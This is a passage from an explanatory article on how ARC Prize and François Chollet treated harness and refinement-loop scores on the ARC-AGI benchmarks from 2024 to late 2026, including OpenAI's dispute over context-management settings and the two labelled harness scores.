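Poetiq's harness therefore gave its users a level of performance a few days before the next models reached it without the harness. GPT-5.2 is a different model with different training, so its score does not show that Gemini 3 Pro already had the ability to solve the extra 28 tasks. The later scores do not isolate the model's ability either, because they may reflect better reasoning, more refinement inside the companies' own services or more practice on ARC-like puzzles, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributed. ARC-AGI-2 is also becoming less useful for testing this, since a model that scores 84.6% leaves only about 18 tasks unsolved, fewer than the 28 that Poetiq's harness added.

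## How ARC Prize and François Chollet treated harness scores

In 2024 ARC Prize ranked harnesses and plain models together on a secondary public leaderboard. The main leaderboard was for the Kaggle competition, which offered the prize money and excluded commercial models. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, Greenblatt's harness scored 43%, while GPT-4o, the model it used, scored 5% alone. ARC Prize marked the plain models as baselines but gave harnesses no category of their own.

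That 38-point gap is wider than Poetiq's later one. ARC Prize put effort into verifying systems that used a lot of test-time compute, and did not respond to the gap with a rule against harnesses. For an entry by researchers at MIT and Cornell, it worked with the computing company Modal to provide the credits and infrastructure for the run.

### Chollet's own statements

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet what GPT-5 would have to do to convince him that it was on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chollet wanted to see a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a truly novel task. A model trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles would not qualify, because it would still be relying on memorization.

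In December 2024 Chollet proposed that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A month later, in a post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that it "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

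These remarks were not about harnesses, but they explain why a record score would not have persuaded him that a system was generally intelligent.

### The "Year of the Refinement Loop"

Mike Knoop announced the year's results for ARC Prize in a post of 5 December 2025 subtitled "Year of the Refinement Loop". He called refinement loops the central theme driving progress towards AGI in 2025, and wrote that "from an information theory perspective, refinement is intelligence". The January 2026 technical report by Chollet, Knoop and two colleagues also called the loops the central theme but left out the line equating refinement with intelligence, so that line is best read as Knoop's own view.

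ARC Prize also verified Poetiq's 54% run and added a leaderboard category, Model Refinements, for harnesses around commercial models. Readers could now distinguish Gemini 3 Pro's own score of 31% from the 54% it reached with Poetiq's harness.

Berman and Pang each won a runner-up paper award of $2,500. ARC Prize received 90 papers and chose three main winners and five runners-up. Higher-scoring systems did not always win higher prizes. The $50,000 first prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that revises its own answer in up to 16 steps. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 29.4% for Berman's system. The third prize went to a system that scored 4% without any pretraining.

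Chollet and colleagues say that the top three awards recognized novel approaches that advance the understanding of fluid intelligence. In all three winning systems, a network learns by changing its weights. Berman and Pang instead used Grok 4 to search for solutions without changing its weights.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Knoop's post and the technical report both qualify the praise. The harnesses that ARC Prize had seen were domain-specific. Knoop thought developers could build general-purpose ones with tools such as GEPA and DSPy, which automatically improve the prompts in a system that calls a language model. Even those would need some way to check answers and an underlying model with enough knowledge of the domain.

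ARC Prize expected general refinement techniques to move "behind the API", into the services that AI companies sell, so that customers would see only a better model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the foundation's next benchmark, cites chain-of-thought prompting as a precedent. This technique, which gets a model to reason in writing before it answers, was first applied to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. If harnesses go the same way, gains first listed under Model Refinements will later count as part of a model's own score.

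Knoop also distinguished between accuracy and efficiency. The Grand Prize required 85% on a contest budget of about 20 cents per task, and Poetiq had reached 54% at about $31 per task. He considered the remaining accuracy gap mainly an engineering problem but thought closing the efficiency gap would take new ideas. Chollet and colleagues repeated this assessment in January.

The accuracy forecast held up well, since Google's Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The efficiency forecast is harder to judge. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in December 2026 with systems that run offline. Yi-Chia Chen won the Grand Prize with a system that scored 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). If the contest's computing limits were close to those of 2025, the efficiency gap closed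 within a year. The scores alone do not show whether closing it took new ideas or better engineering of old ones.

ARC Prize could, without contradiction, praise the method and deny that it amounted to AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A refinement loop adapts to a new puzzle during the test, as Chollet had asked for in 2024, but it works only where the model has knowledge of the domain and the harness can check the model's answers.

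Knoop found this dependence on knowledge strange because, he said, human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge". He gave no evidence for that, and people, too, reason better about subjects they know well. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that people can solve ARC puzzles without having practised on them, which the human tests support.

Chollet's proposed sign of AGI had still not appeared by March 2026, when ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3. People could solve every task in it, while the best commercial models scored below 1%.

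### No harnesses in official ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC Prize became stricter about harnesses in early 2026. On 3 February it announced a verified score for Land's system. By 27 February Imbue had submitted its harness for testing on the semi-private set and learned that evaluation of new community submissions was on hold. Imbue did not give a reason.

ARC Prize explicitly ruled out harnesses for official ARC-AGI-3 scores. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The foundation argued that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding", and it wanted to measure the model rather than "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for these games. The rule applies Chollet's 2019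 argument about the programmer and the IQ test.

The foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains from engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games.

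The example shows only that the harness's gains were unreliable, not that they never transfer to new games. TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked from, so by the foundation's description, the harness helped with one unseen game and failed on another. The jump to 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the game's text format and play well once it had a suitable strategy.

### OpenAI's objection

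A test without a harness still needs software to pass the game to the model and send back its moves. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that this software had lowered its model's scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. With the changed settings, the model also used about a sixth as many output tokens.

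The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model worked out on its twelfth move that stepping on a red tile rotates the board, it would have to work that out again on the thirteenth unless it had put the discovery in its visible reply. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the earlier reasoning available. The second, compaction, summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI uses both in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

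These settings are a form of context management, which controls how much of the earlier interaction stays in a model's input. Unlike a refinement loop, context management does not test solutions or send back errors. It would also have made little difference to a model tested alone on ARC-AGI-2, because the whole puzzle fits into one request and there are no earlier moves to keep or drop.

Developers have built refinement loops for ARC-AGI-3 too. In Ryan Brown's Retrodict, which ARC Prize lists on its community leaderboard, the agent must show that a proposed rule reproduces the game's recorded history before it makes another move. The recorded moves serve the same purpose as demonstration pairs. A model that remembers its failed moves can run these checks without a harness, so better memory may lead to more refinement, but the model then has to come up with the procedure itself.

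Chollet accepted much of the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings acceptable if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are open to all customers. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he could accept that if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

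Chollet was discussing ARC-AGI-3, but the same test applied to the 2025 systems would exclude the ARC solvers of Berman, Pang and Poetiq and allow Deep Think, a general product.

### Two labelled scores

ARC Prize's solution was to report two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own context management. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet and Knoop reviewed before publication in September 2026, includes these results for the semi-private games:

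| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every reasoning setting. Poetiq's loop had also raised the score, but at about 38 times the cost of running the model alone. Astra scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. This suggests that lost memory accounted for much of the model's lower score under the Standard harness.

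With these names, ARC Prize also conceded part of OpenAI's point. In the spring, it had described a similar minimal set-up as using no harness. It still believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it did not claim that Astra was AGI even at 99.9%.

People mix up the results despite clear labels. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. But Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role, because the adapter contains no strategy for the games and Astra still had to work out their rules.

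### The rules and leaderboards in late 2026

As of November 2026, ARC Prize's policy was still to test models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without harnesses. It encouraged developers to build harnesses and post the results on the community leaderboard.

To qualify for the main Verified Leaderboard, a commercial model service must have revenue of more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers is under pressure to make its model generally useful and has less reason to tune it to one benchmark. Revenue is a rough proxy for this, since large AI companies also advertise their ARC scores.

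Harness developers can also reach the Verified Leaderboard through the community leaderboard, from which ARC Prize may select an exceptional open-source entry for verification. The foundation's board decides which claims to pursue and can consult a panel of three academics. ARC Prize tells developers to assume by default that their entries won't be verified. The developer must publish the full solution, use only commercially available model services and supply a Kaggle notebook that finishes within 12 hours. The usual $10,000 cap applies, and ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for a new verified high score.

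Entries on the community leaderboard must be "general purpose and reproducible". The board includes harnesses of the kind Knoop called domain-specific, so ARC Prize applies the general-purpose condition loosely, or at least did not remove older entries that fail it. Developers report their own scores, except on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where ARC Prize runs the evaluations itself.

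This board now lists Berman's 29.4% and Pang's 26.0% as semi-private results. No later entry has a semi-private score. For example, the company Noemon lists 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for an April 2026 harness around Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it measured that score itself on public tasks.

Poetiq is not on the community board, although the testing policy links to Poetiq's and Berman's code as example submissions. ARC Prize's guide to the main leaderboard covers reasoning systems, base LLMs and Kaggle systems, but not Model Refinements, the category ARC Prize introduced when it verified Poetiq's 54%.
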